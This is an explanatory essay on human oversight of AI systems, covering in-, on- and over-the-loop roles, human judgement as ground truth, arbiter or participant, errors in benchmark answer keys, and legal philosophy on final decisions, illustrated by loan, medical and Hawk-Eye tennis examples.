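# Human oversight of AI: people as arbiters, as ground truth and as participants

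## What it means to have a human in the loop

An automated system has a human in the loop when a person must act before its output takes effect. For example, a radiologist confirms the bleed that a program marked on a head scan before anyone treats the patient, or a caseworker signs a fraud finding before the agency stops the payments. Human oversight is a broader term. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its outputs, workings or context of use create a risk. They consider oversight effective if it makes harms less likely or less severe.

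Lawmakers favor keeping a human in the loop, and the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. But the phrase is vague about what the person does, what she can change, and how to treat her judgment when she and the system disagree.

### Where the person stands

People are involved in an AI system in three ways. During training, they supply labels (such as whether a scan shows a tumour) or ratings (such as which of two answers is better), and developers fit the system to these. Once the system is in use, a person may approve its outputs one at a time, or watch it run and step in when something looks wrong.

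Practitioners sometimes confuse approving an AI system's outputs with rating them for training. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026, Maxine Setiawan of the consultancy Accenture described having someone there to approve or decline as an old way of thinking about oversight, from the days of reinforcement learning with human feedback. But that method uses people's ratings to train a model, which changes what it will tend to produce for everybody later on. Someone who approves or declines an output changes what happens to one applicant, and the system will keep making the same mistake unless those decisions are used to train it.

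### In, on and over the loop

The idea that people and machines can share control to varying degrees is usually traced to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms and sensors. Much of the report concerns supervisory control, in which a machine makes its own decisions for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it remotely and occasionally takes the controls or reprograms it.

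Their scale of levels of automation has ten steps. At level one, the person does everything except carry out the action, which she leaves to the computer. At the next levels, the computer lists options and then, higher up, recommends one. At level five, it picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it picks an action and tells her in time for her to stop it. Above that, it acts first and tells her afterwards, and at a higher level it tells her only if she asks. At level ten, it decides both whether to act and whether to tell her.

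The line between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop" falls between levels five and six. A person in the loop must act before anything happens, while a person on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can intervene. If she doesn't respond, the system does nothing at level five but goes ahead at level six, which matters a lot when she is tired, busy or slow. In debates over autonomous weapons, the same two phrases distinguish a person who must start an attack from one who can only abort it.

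The meaning of "over the loop" is less settled. The term fits people who decide what the system is for, set its limits, read the aggregate figures and can have it retrained or withdrawn, but who don't handle individual outputs. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists a similar position as "human-in-command". A hospital may have people in several positions at once. In examples from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer watches for a slow decline in the model's performance across many patients, and a compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. People are out of the loop when nobody reviews the decisions or can step in, as with a hiring program that rejects applicants by itself.

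Johann Laux, who leads a research project on oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, said on the same podcast that AI agents, which act on their own recommendations over several steps, may push people out of the loop and onto it. Concern about supervisory jobs is much older than these agents. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", and people in such jobs tend to check less than they should.

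*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines a human in the loop broadly, as anyone involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm, including some whom others would describe as on the loop. The definition deliberately includes people who merely rubber-stamp, because the law regularly puts people into automated decisions without making sure that they can do anything useful there. Who counts also depends on where the loop is taken to begin. In the paper's example, every lift passenger is in the loop if the lift's task includes choosing the floor, but if the task is only to travel to the requested floor, the loop lost its human long ago, when lifts stopped needing operators.

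Knowing when the person acts still leaves open how much she can change. Chiodo and colleagues borrow a tool from the theory of computation to describe this. An oracle machine is a program that can stop at certain points, put a question to an outside source and carry on with the answer. They treat the person as that source, and they call a question real only if different answers could lead to different outputs. Pressing an emergency stop does not count. This gives them three kinds of arrangement, which they illustrate with a route planner:

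- In trivial monitoring there are no real questions. The planner offers one route and the driver takes it or ignores it.
- In endpoint action there is exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. The planner offers the fastest route, the most economical one and a few others, and the driver picks. (In the mathematics, this is a many-one reduction to the human oracle.)
- In involved interaction there are several real questions, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver says that she wants to visit her sister, the planner asks when and with whom, and the result may be advice to take the train. (This is a Turing reduction, which allows any number of calls to the oracle.)

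They favour involved interaction because it gives the person more chances to catch a problem before the end, though they accept that each extra question makes the outcome harder to predict and explain. Their categories also don't match the usual terms. The driver with a single route is in the loop by the definition above, because nothing happens until she turns the wheel, but she has no influence on the route. Similarly, a rule that requires a person's signature can put her in the loop while letting her decide only whether to sign.

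### What the person is there to provide

Crootof and colleagues count nine reasons why a regulator might want a person involved. Most of the arguments for human oversight rest on five things that the person might bring:

- Error correction: she notices that the output is wrong and fixes it.
- Outside information: she knows something that the system does not. A program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, and the surgeon knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one.
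- Legitimacy: she can give reasons, and people may accept a decision more readily if a person took part in it. Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, whose study Crootof and colleagues cite, found that a legal decision seemed less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the way the data had been gathered mattered far more.
- Accountability: somebody answers for the result. Ali Shah, also of Accenture, gave the case of a person who applies for a bank loan and expects that somebody there helped to make the decision.
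- A way to stop the system when it malfunctions, as a pilot should be able to take over from an autopilot that has put the plane into a dive.

Some other reasons for having a human in the loop have little to do with the quality of the decision. A regulator could require human approval of individual trades simply to slow down high-frequency trading, and a profession may want its members in the loop to protect their jobs.

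The five functions of a human in the loop have different requirements, so having a person present does not guarantee all of them. Correcting errors takes skill in the subject and time to use it. Bringing in outside information takes contact with the case and permission to act on what one learns. Legitimacy requires reasons that the affected person can follow and dispute, accountability requires real authority over the outcome, and stopping a runaway system requires speed and a switch that works. An officer who signs every refusal without reading it gives the applicant a named person to complain to but corrects no errors. A technician with an off switch can halt a system that is refusing everybody, but may not know whether any particular refusal was right.

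The case of Michigan's unemployment agency shows how much these jobs can differ. Its automated system, MIDAS, flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that they often did not check and, if no reply came, began to take their tax refunds and wages, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues recount that a later audit found 93 percent of these findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human reviewer had taken part. This was not a controlled comparison, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but the reviewers appear to have corrected many errors. Even so, nearly half of the accusations that went through review were false, and each now had a person's judgement behind it. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination. Whether that is a good remedy depends on which of the five jobs the person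 is meant to do, which a promise of involvement leaves open.

### One loan refusal, told three ways

A further question is what standing the person's judgement has once she has given it. Suppose a baker applies to a bank for a loan. The bank lends only when the chance of default is below 20 percent, and its system estimates his at 26 percent, so the system refuses him. A loan officer acts as reviewer, meaning she checks the output and may accept, change or reject it. She phones the baker, learns that he has just signed a contract to supply a hotel, puts the risk at 10 percent and concludes that the bank should lend.

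Suppose the bank is testing the system, and its developers treat the officer's conclusion as the right answer. They record the system's refusal as an error because it differs from her conclusion, regardless of whether the baker would have repaid. She is serving as ground truth, the fact or settled answer used to score a judgement. Strictly speaking, her conclusion is a reference label, a recorded answer that stands in for ground truth and may be mistaken.

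Suppose instead that the baker has appealed, and that the bank's rules give the officer the last word. She overrides the refusal, and the bank lends him the money. Eight months later he stops repaying it. Her forecast was poor, but the bank cannot undo the loan by showing that the system was right. She is an arbiter, a person whose decision settles a question for practical purposes, whether or not it is correct.

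In the last version, the bank combines the two estimates. If it gives them equal weight, the risk comes to 18 percent and the baker gets his loan. If it gives the officer's estimate a quarter of the weight, the risk comes to 22 percent and he is refused, although her estimate still counted. The officer is a participant here, someone whose judgement is weighed with the system's to reach a decision.

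The officer did the same work each time. She read the file and reached the same conclusion, so nobody could tell her role by watching her. Her role depends on what the bank does with that conclusion. Banks and hospitals can also change the role afterwards without noticing. If the officer decides an appeal as arbiter, and next year a developer uses the bank's old decisions as training labels, a judgement that only had to be final becomes the standard for what is right.

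### Sensitivity and specificity

A single accuracy figure hides too much when comparing a person with a system, so both are usually scored on sensitivity, the share of real cases they flag, and specificity, the share of non-cases they leave unflagged. In lending, a real case is an applicant who would default, and flagging an applicant means refusing the loan. Suppose we know how every applicant would have turned out, though no bank can know this in practice.

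1. A thousand people apply, of whom 100 would default and 900 would repay.
2. The system refuses 80 of the 100 defaulters, so its sensitivity is 80 percent.
3. It accepts 810 of the 900 good payers, so its specificity is 90 percent.
4. It has therefore refused 170 people, and 90 of them would have repaid.
5. An officer rereads those 170 refusals and has the last word.
6. She upholds 56 of the 80 sound refusals and overturns the other 24. Those 24 are false overrides, rejections of an output that was right.
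7. She overturns 72 of the 90 mistaken refusals and upholds 18.
8. Officer and system together have stopped 56 of the 100 defaulters, a sensitivity of 56 percent.
9. They have accepted 882 of the 900 good payers, a specificity of 98 percent.
10. Total mistakes have fallen from 110 to 62, while defaulters who get a loan have risen from 20 to 44.

The officer's review clearly improves accuracy, but accuracy is a poor guide here. A bank that granted every loan would make only 100 mistakes, fewer than the system's 110, yet it would catch no defaulters. The review spares 72 good payers from being turned away and lets through 24 more defaulters, so it is worth having only if a default costs the bank less than three times as much as turning away a good payer. In cancer screening, few people would accept missing 24 more tumours to spare 72 healthy people a false alarm.

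Raising one of the two measures usually lowers the other in this way. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, a classifier that catches more of the cancerous lesions in skin photographs will typically also flag more harmless ones. The design of the review also affects which measure a reviewer can improve. This officer sees only refusals, so she can raise specificity but not sensitivity, because she never sees the 20 defaulters whom the system accepted.

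## When human judgement counts as ground truth

When the bank's developers marked the system wrong for disagreeing with the loan officer, they treated her conclusion as the right answer. This is reasonable for some questions, because a person's judgement is what makes the answer right. If a user prefers the shorter of two summaries, no measurement could show that she prefers the longer one, and whether a patient consents to an operation depends on the patient. For other questions, the judgement only stands in for a fact. Whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour doesn't depend on how a radiologist reads it, and the baker will repay or default whatever the officer thinks of him.

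### Could all the judges be mistaken?

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether every judge could be wrong at once. Ten radiologists may all call a lump harmless, and a biopsy or a cancer that appears in the next few years may prove them wrong.

Mathematicians can be wrong together too. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems for testing AI models, and its first public sample problem contained a formula that made no sense. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader was apparently the first to report the error, and the problem's author confirmed it. A program can check a proof written in the formal language Lean, but somebody still has to state the problem correctly, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* points out.

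Essay grades are a mixed case. Examiners can all fail to notice that a pupil copied a paragraph or got the date of a battle wrong. But if they agree that one essay is more elegant than another, it is hard to think of a discovery that would prove them wrong.

Whether human ratings of toxicity count as ground truth depends on what "toxic" means. If it means that a comment insults the people it is about, their reactions are the ground truth, and a panel from outside that group can be unanimously wrong about those reactions. If it means that a comment breaks a website's written rules, the whole panel can misread the rules. A dataset that doesn't define "toxic" may contain both kinds of label.

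Even a preference can be recorded wrongly, because people misclick or change their minds. The remedy is to ask the same person again, whereas a doubtful diagnosis calls for better evidence. A preference is also only a proxy when used to answer another question. For example, users' preference for an answer is decisive evidence of what they like but only weak evidence that the answer is accurate.

### What wrong labels do to a score

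Suppose a developer tests a system on 1,000 yes/no questions of fact. The reference labels are right 90 percent of the time, the system is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that the system is no more likely to slip where the label is wrong than anywhere else. The questions then divide up like this:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 855 | 95 |
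| System wrong | 45 | 5 |

The system matches the label on 860 questions, so it appears 86 percent accurate. These matches include the five questions that both got wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question are always the same. A perfect system would match only the 900 correct labels and score 90 percent. A system that copied all the labellers' mistakes would score 100 percent despite being right only 90 percent of the time, so the least accurate of the three systems would score highest.

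In general, if the system's true accuracy is *a* and the labels' accuracy is *q*, the expected score is *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). With labels that are 90 percent right, this is 0.1 + 0.8*a*, so each point of real improvement adds only 0.8 of a point to the score. Noisy labels narrow the gaps between systems' scores but keep the systems in the right order, as long as the system's errors are independent of the labels' errors. If they aren't, the order can change. The system above would score 95 percent if all 50 of its errors fell on questions with wrong labels, and 85 percent if none did.

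### The Dawid-Skene model

A common way to improve labels is to ask several people and take the majority answer, but this gives a careless labeller the same vote as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the true answers and each labeller's reliability together, without an answer key. For yes/no labels it works as follows:

1. Give each item a provisional answer, usually the majority vote.
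2. Treat these answers as true. Work out how common "yes" is, and calculate each labeller's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those rates to calculate, for each item, the probability that the true answer is yes. Labellers with better records now count for more.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, counting an item at 80 percent as 0.8 of a yes and 0.2 of a no. Stop when the numbers settle.

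For example, suppose half of a set of scans show a tumour. The method estimates Anna's sensitivity and specificity at 95 percent and Ben's and Carl's at 60 percent. On one scan, Anna reports a tumour and Ben and Carl don't. If there is a tumour, the chance of these three reports is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.152. If there is none, it is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.018. The probability of a tumour is therefore 0.152 / 0.170, about 89 percent, even though the vote was two to one against.

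The method can identify Anna as the good reader without the correct answers by comparing how often the readers agree with each other. With these accuracies, Anna agrees with each of the men on 59 percent of scans, while the men agree with each other on only 52 percent, a pattern that one good reader and two poor ones would produce.

However, the calculation assumes that labellers make their mistakes independently. If Ben and Carl trained under the same teacher and both mistake a certain kind of scar for a tumour, they will agree more often. The method will then raise its estimate of their accuracy and may lower its estimate of Anna's, even though she was right about the scars. It can correct individual slips, but not a mistake that most of the labellers share.

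### The case for keeping disagreement

The Dawid-Skene model also assumes that each item has one true answer, so it treats any remaining disagreement as error. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, objects to this assumption. It cites findings that people are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial identity, and that men's ratings of street safety missed risks that women experience.

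Suppose ten people rate a comment that mocks a minority's religion. Seven outsiders find it harmless and three members of the minority find it insulting. A majority vote labels the comment harmless. If the same split recurs, the Dawid-Skene method may do worse, because it will rate the three members as unreliable and give them less weight on the next comment. Two alternatives are to record the split or to train a model to predict how each person or group would respond. The website's operator can then decide openly whose reaction should count.

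Combining labels always involves a choice of this kind, even on questions that look factual. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections of news summaries that experts had checked against the original articles. In SummEval, a summary counts as faithful only if all three experts give it the top mark, so one objection is enough to fail it. In QAGS-C, a sentence passes if two of the three experts accept it.

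Keeping disagreement has limits. If ten radiologists split seven to three over a tumour, at least three of them are wrong, and the split is useful mainly as a sign of doubt. Some splits come from tiredness or a misclick, and Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, concede that their data on medical chatbots can't separate such slips from real differences of opinion. Some decisions also need a single answer, as when a moderator must either remove a comment or leave it up. The case for keeping disagreement is strongest where people's reactions determine the right answer, because a majority label then discards part of the truth.

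### Answer keys that turned out to be wrong

On questions of fact, better AI systems have started to expose errors in answer keys that experts had approved. In the FrontierMath benchmark, for example, mathematicians write the problems and other mathematicians review them. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, reviewed a random subsample a second time and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. It later wrote in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of problems and, to be cautious, assumed an error rate of 10 percent.

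Both figures were far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags. A month later, 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed, together 42 percent of the original 350, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models scored higher across the board on the corrected version and that their ranking stayed similar. This is roughly what one would expect if the models' mistakes were largely unrelated to the mistakes in the answer key.

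In programming benchmarks, tests that people wrote usually serve as the reference label. SWE-bench Verified uses real problems from open-source projects, and a model succeeds if its code passes the tests that came with the original human fix. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 of them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required particular details of the code. For example, one set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name failed.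 In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

The flawed tasks found make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, which helps find tests that reject good work but is a poor way to find tests that accept bad work.

OpenAI also found something close to the system that copies the labellers' mistakes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a specific parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning included knowledge of the release notes that had introduced it. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions from memory. Such a model can pass a faulty test because its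 training data included the required answer.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final call, judged 200 of them broken, while a separate team of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. The leading pass rate had by then reached 80.3 percent, so the top model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the full set. One likely reason is that some tests accept incomplete work, a flaw the engineers reported more often than the agents did. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports an audit of the entire set that put the share of unsolvable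 tasks at 15 to 24 percent, a narrower category than broken tasks.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately PhD-level specialists could check claims in long, AI-written research reports. Each specialist had published in the field, proposed the research questions and chosen the reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden test items with known answers. Some were true claims the researchers had checked against a cited source, and the others contained planted errors, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests, yet without help they got only 60.8 percent of the test items right.

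Four in five of the test items contained planted errors, but only 27 percent of the ordinary claims in the test set lacked support. The 60.8 percent therefore mostly measures how often specialists catch an error, and their accuracy on an ordinary report could be quite different. Still, it is a poor result for anyone who wants to use one specialist's verdict as ground truth.

### Judging only the disagreements

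Relabelling everything is expensive, so several research teams in 2026 have instead asked people to review only the items where a model's answer differs from the label, or where labellers or models give different answers. Huang and colleagues also had their specialists do this. Whenever a model's answer differed from the current label, the model had to supply evidence, and a specialist decided whether its argument was stronger than the existing one for the label. Accuracy on the test items rose from 60.8 percent to 80.4 percent after one round, and to 90.9 percent after three rounds with increasingly strong models. The three rounds together took about half as much expert time as the original labelling.

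Cecil and Freedman did something similar with 541 chatbot answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers labelled the answers section by section, and GPT-5 searched for errors separately. Medical experts and fact-checkers then ruled on 834 sections, 95 percent of which were disagreements. By those rulings, an individual first labeller had caught only about a fifth of the errors. Only 2 percent of the errors GPT-5 reported looked genuine when checked against the sections on which all the first labellers agreed, but 90 percent did once the researchers added the rulings. GPT-5 had flagged many of the sections for review, which helps its score. The reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other, with pairs of medical experts agreeing on 81 percent of the sections they both saw and pairs of fact-checkers on 67 percent.

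People who review disputes can also lean too far towards the model. In Atasoy and colleagues' study of news summaries, when two models' labels both differed from the existing one, the reviewers sided with the models in 71 percent of cases in QAGS-C and 87 percent in SummEval. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they read the models' reasons before deciding. If they couldn't agree, a vote among five labels decided the result, and two of those labels came from the models under test. Munir and colleagues report that people who check machine-made labels tend to confirm plausible ones, so some of the models' apparent success may come from the review's design.

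In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used blinded reviewers when comparing GPT-6 with JEV, a much cheaper model that gives verdicts without explanations. On 69 disputed items from the JudgeBench benchmark, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. An item was reviewed if either model's verdict differed from its label, so the reviewers may have upheld the label on some of the 57 rather than found it wrong.

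A natural objection to all this work is that it hardly deals with the items on which everyone agreed, so any mistake that the labels and the models share will stay in the answer key. Atasoy and colleagues, for example, treat unanimous labels as correct.

How much this matters depends on how many errors the labels and the system share. In the table above, they disagree on 140 questions. A flawless reviewer who looked only at those would correct 95 labels and leave 5 wrong ones, raising the labels from 90 to 99.5 percent correct. Now suppose the system still makes 50 mistakes, but the labels contain all of them too. The system and the labels then disagree on only 50 questions, and the reviewer correctly changes the label to the system's answer each time. The other 50 wrong labels remain, so the labels and the system are both 95 percent correct, but the system scores 100 percent against the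 labels.

Huang and colleagues could count shared mistakes because they knew the true answers to their test items. In 11.2 percent of cases, the specialist and the model were both wrong, and the specialists corrected none of these mistakes during the review. These cases made up more than half of the errors left after the first round. By the end of the third round, the total error rate had fallen to 9.1 percent, so the specialists must have fixed some of the shared mistakes by then. If a stronger model gets such an item right, it creates a disagreement that a person can review.

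Cecil and Freedman had the same problem. They designed some of their prompts to introduce an error, but in 35 sections where they expected one, neither the first labellers nor GPT-5 reported it. A reviewer saw these sections only because Cecil and Freedman knew where to look. They acknowledge that they have no evidence from a random sample.

When a person reviews only the items on which models disagree, it makes sense to check some of the items on which they agree as well. In *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), two models labelled 800 claims from reviews of scientific papers, and a person decided wherever the models disagreed. Two annotators then labelled 300 of the claims by hand as a separate audit. The earlier labels matched theirs on 90.3 percent of these claims, so by the annotators' standard about one label in ten was still wrong after a person had settled the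 disagreements.

Having new judges review a fresh sample only helps if they can see what the first judges missed. Epoch AI's early second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 5 percent of problems, while the later AI-assisted audit found them in 42 percent. The benchmark may have changed in between, but the second group of mathematicians probably missed many of the same errors as the first. Planting errors avoids this difficulty because researchers know the answers beforehand, but it only measures how well people catch the kinds of mistake researchers thought to plant.

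## What an arbiter does, and why a final decision need not be a correct one

People let an arbiter have the last word, even though she may be wrong, when a dispute has to end. A tennis match can't wait until everyone agrees where the ball landed, and a builder with an unpaid bill needs a ruling that his customer can't keep reopening. Epoch AI, by contrast, could correct its mathematics benchmark long after other mathematicians had approved the answers, and then rescore the models.

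An arbiter has final authority, the power to settle what happens next. This differs from epistemic authority, which a person has when her word is good evidence of what is true. A retired surgeon may know better than anyone whether an operation is wise, but the hospital doesn't have to follow her advice. A referee's decision stands even when half the spectators had a better view.

### Hart's scorer and Jackson's court

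In chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart uses a game to explain the difference between a final decision and a correct one. At first the players keep score themselves, applying a scoring rule as well as they can. Later they appoint an official scorer and agree that his rulings are final. The scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If he misses a goal, the players can truthfully say he got it wrong, but saying so doesn't change the score.

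Hart contrasts this with "scorer's discretion", a game in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says, so the scorer can't make a mistake. Hart thought that players could accept an occasional wrong ruling and still be playing the original game. But if the scorer regularly ignored the scoring rule and the players went along with it, they would be playing scorer's discretion instead.

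Hart argued against the claim that the law is whatever the courts say it is. A supreme court's ruling stands even when it is mistaken, but the judges still have rules to follow, and critics can use the same rules to show that the court was wrong. As *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out, he accepted that judges have some discretion. Where the existing rules don't settle a case, he thought, courts create new ones, and there may be no right answer until they do. The loan officer who decided the baker's appeal was in a simpler position, because her forecast could turn out to be wrong even though the bank had made her decision final.

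In the US Supreme Court case *Brown v. Allen* (1953), which concerned how thoroughly federal courts should re-examine state criminal trials, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that he and his fellow justices were "infallible only because we are final". He observed that whenever one court reviews another's decisions, it reverses some of them because different judges have different outlooks, so a reversal doesn't prove that the higher court did better justice. A court above the Supreme Court, he argued, would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

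Jackson's argument also applies to statistics on human review. Suppose a hospital's doctors reject 30 percent of an AI system's recommendations. The doctors and the system often disagree, but the rejection rate doesn't show how often the doctors were right. To find that out, the hospital needs a standard other than the doctors' own decisions.

### Raz's arbitrator

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that an arbitrator's decision replaces the reasons it was based on. When two people agree to do as an arbitrator decides, he should base his decision on the reasons that already apply to them, such as what their contract requires and who broke it. Once he has decided, the loser can't refuse to pay on the ground that her arguments were stronger, because they asked him to settle that question. If each party obeyed only when she agreed with him, there would be no point in having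 an arbitrator.

Raz lets the parties ignore the decision if the arbitrator took a bribe or was drunk, or if important new evidence turns up. He also distinguishes great mistakes from clear ones. A long sum could be off by thousands without anyone noticing until they add it up again. A much smaller mistake may be obvious, as when exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction but the total is a whole number. An institution can let losing parties object to clear mistakes without reopening every dispute, because people can see such mistakes without redoing the reasoning. For the same reason, a reviewer who has two minutes for each case will catch clear mistakes more easily than great ones.

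### Rawls's three kinds of procedure

Whether a decision could be wrong at all depends on whether there is a standard for the right result apart from the procedure. John Rawls uses this test in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to distinguish three kinds of procedural justice:

- In perfect procedural justice, there is such a standard and a procedure that guarantees the right result. If people want equal slices of a cake, they can have the person who cuts it take the last slice.
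- In imperfect procedural justice, there is a standard but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict a defendant only if he committed the crime, yet a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man.
- In pure procedural justice, there is no separate standard. If people freely make a series of fair bets, the way the money ends up is fair because they got there by fair bets.

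Most decisions that people share with AI systems, such as lending and diagnosis, are like the criminal trial. A bank that followed its appeals procedure exactly can defend how it treated the baker, but its decision may still have been wrong. A lottery for school places is closer to the fair bets. Somebody could rig the computer that runs the draw, but it makes no sense to call a computer that hasn't been rigged more accurate than a person pulling names from a hat.

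### Two arguments for a human last word

One common argument for giving people the last word is that they judge better:

1. The last word should go to whoever is more likely to be right.
2. When a person and a system disagree, the person is more likely to be right.
3. Therefore, the person should have the last word.

The claim about disagreements may not hold when the system is more accurate than the reviewer. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes/no questions, the system disagreed with the less accurate human labels 140 times, and the labels were right in only 45 of those cases. If a reviewer as accurate as the labels always insisted on her own answer, the number of wrong decisions would rise from 50 to 100.

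A narrower version of the argument can still hold. A system may do better than people overall but worse on a particular kind of case, such as applications from people whose circumstances changed last week. It would then make sense to give people the final decision on those cases, provided they can recognise them.

The other argument is about ending disputes in a way that the parties can accept and contest:

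1. Disputes have to end, so some decision must stand even if the loser thinks it is wrong.
2. The loser has good reason to accept the decision only if she could put her case, can learn and challenge the reasons, and has somebody who answers for the result.
3. Only a person can hear her case, give her reasons and answer for the result.
4. Therefore, a person should have the last word.

Greater accuracy doesn't refute any of these premises. A system that is right 99 percent of the time might still refuse the baker a loan without telling him why. But the need to end disputes isn't a reason to prefer people, since a coin toss would end them too. The argument depends on its weakest claim, that only a person can hear the parties, explain the decision and answer for it. A system can take in the parties' arguments and write out reasons, and a company can answer for its software's decisions much as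 it answers for its employees'. An official who signs without reading, on the other hand, hasn't heard anyone's case. Some people instead claim that there is a right to a human decision even if a machine does all of this well.

### Does legitimacy depend on accuracy?

A critic could reply that accuracy is part of what makes a decision legitimate, so a more accurate machine weakens both arguments. Raz's theory gives this some support. He holds that someone normally has legitimate authority over you if you would act better on the reasons that apply to you by following her directives than by relying on your own judgement. If a machine's rulings followed those reasons more closely than an arbitrator's did, the theory would seem to favour the machine. But Raz adds that it can be valuable for people to run their lives by their own judgement, which counts against handing over some decisions even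 to a better judge.

We can test the reply by varying accuracy and procedure separately. Suppose a tribunal holds open hearings and publishes its reasons but gets 40 percent of its cases wrong. Losing parties would have little reason to accept its rulings, so a fair hearing isn't enough. Now suppose two tribunals each get 5 percent of their cases wrong, but only one explains its rulings. Most people would rather appear before the one that does, so accuracy isn't enough either.

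The critic is therefore right that a human last word becomes harder to defend as machines improve. In the example above, an insistent reviewer adds 50 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases, and anyone defending her role has to explain what those 50 people got in return. A hearing and an explanation might be worth a small loss of accuracy in a dispute over a parking fine. In cancer screening, where human panels sometimes arbitrate between radiologists and AI, an explanation does little for a patient whose tumour the panel missed.

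### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye

Human oversight usually means that a person reviews a machine's output, but some sports have used machines to review officials' decisions. In 2006, professional tennis began to let players challenge officials' calls. A camera system called Hawk-Eye reconstructed where the ball had landed and showed the result on a screen in the stadium. If the two differed, Hawk-Eye's result replaced the official's call. Players had two or three challenges per set and kept a challenge if it succeeded.

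Hawk-Eye's rulings, like those of Hart's scorer, were final even though they could be wrong. Its makers report an average error of 3.6 millimetres, so it could show a ball that just missed the line as touching it, and the point would stand.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied how Hawk-Eye review affected the officials. Hawk-Eye had recorded some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could compare officials' calls with its measurements in 109 men's matches without review and 589 with it. They treated these measurements, which also covered balls that nobody challenged, as ground truth. A bank, by contrast, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, a problem known as selective labels.

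Once players could challenge calls, officials called more close balls "in". Without review, they wrongly called "in" on about 25 percent of the balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, and with review that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls was 4.1 percentage points lower with review.

The likely reason is that officials wanted to avoid the more awkward kind of reversal. When Hawk-Eye overturned an "in" call during a rally, it was clear who had won the point. A wrong "out" call had already stopped play, so the chair umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players could dispute that decision too. After Hawk-Eye reversed one of their calls, officials also became less likely to make the same kind of mistake again during the match, especially if it was a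 wrong "out" call.

This was not a randomised experiment. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They also can't tell whether officials would have reacted the same way to a human appeal panel.

Hawk-Eye review did not seem to make officials careless. On balls within 100 millimetres of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But on serves within 20 millimetres of the line, the hardest to call, their error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

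Most wrong calls stood because players had to spot them. Within 100 millimetres of the line, Hawk-Eye corrected 34 percent of wrong "in" calls and 22 percent of wrong "out" calls. Officials got about 12.5 of every 100 calls in that range wrong, and 9 of those errors became final because nobody challenged them.

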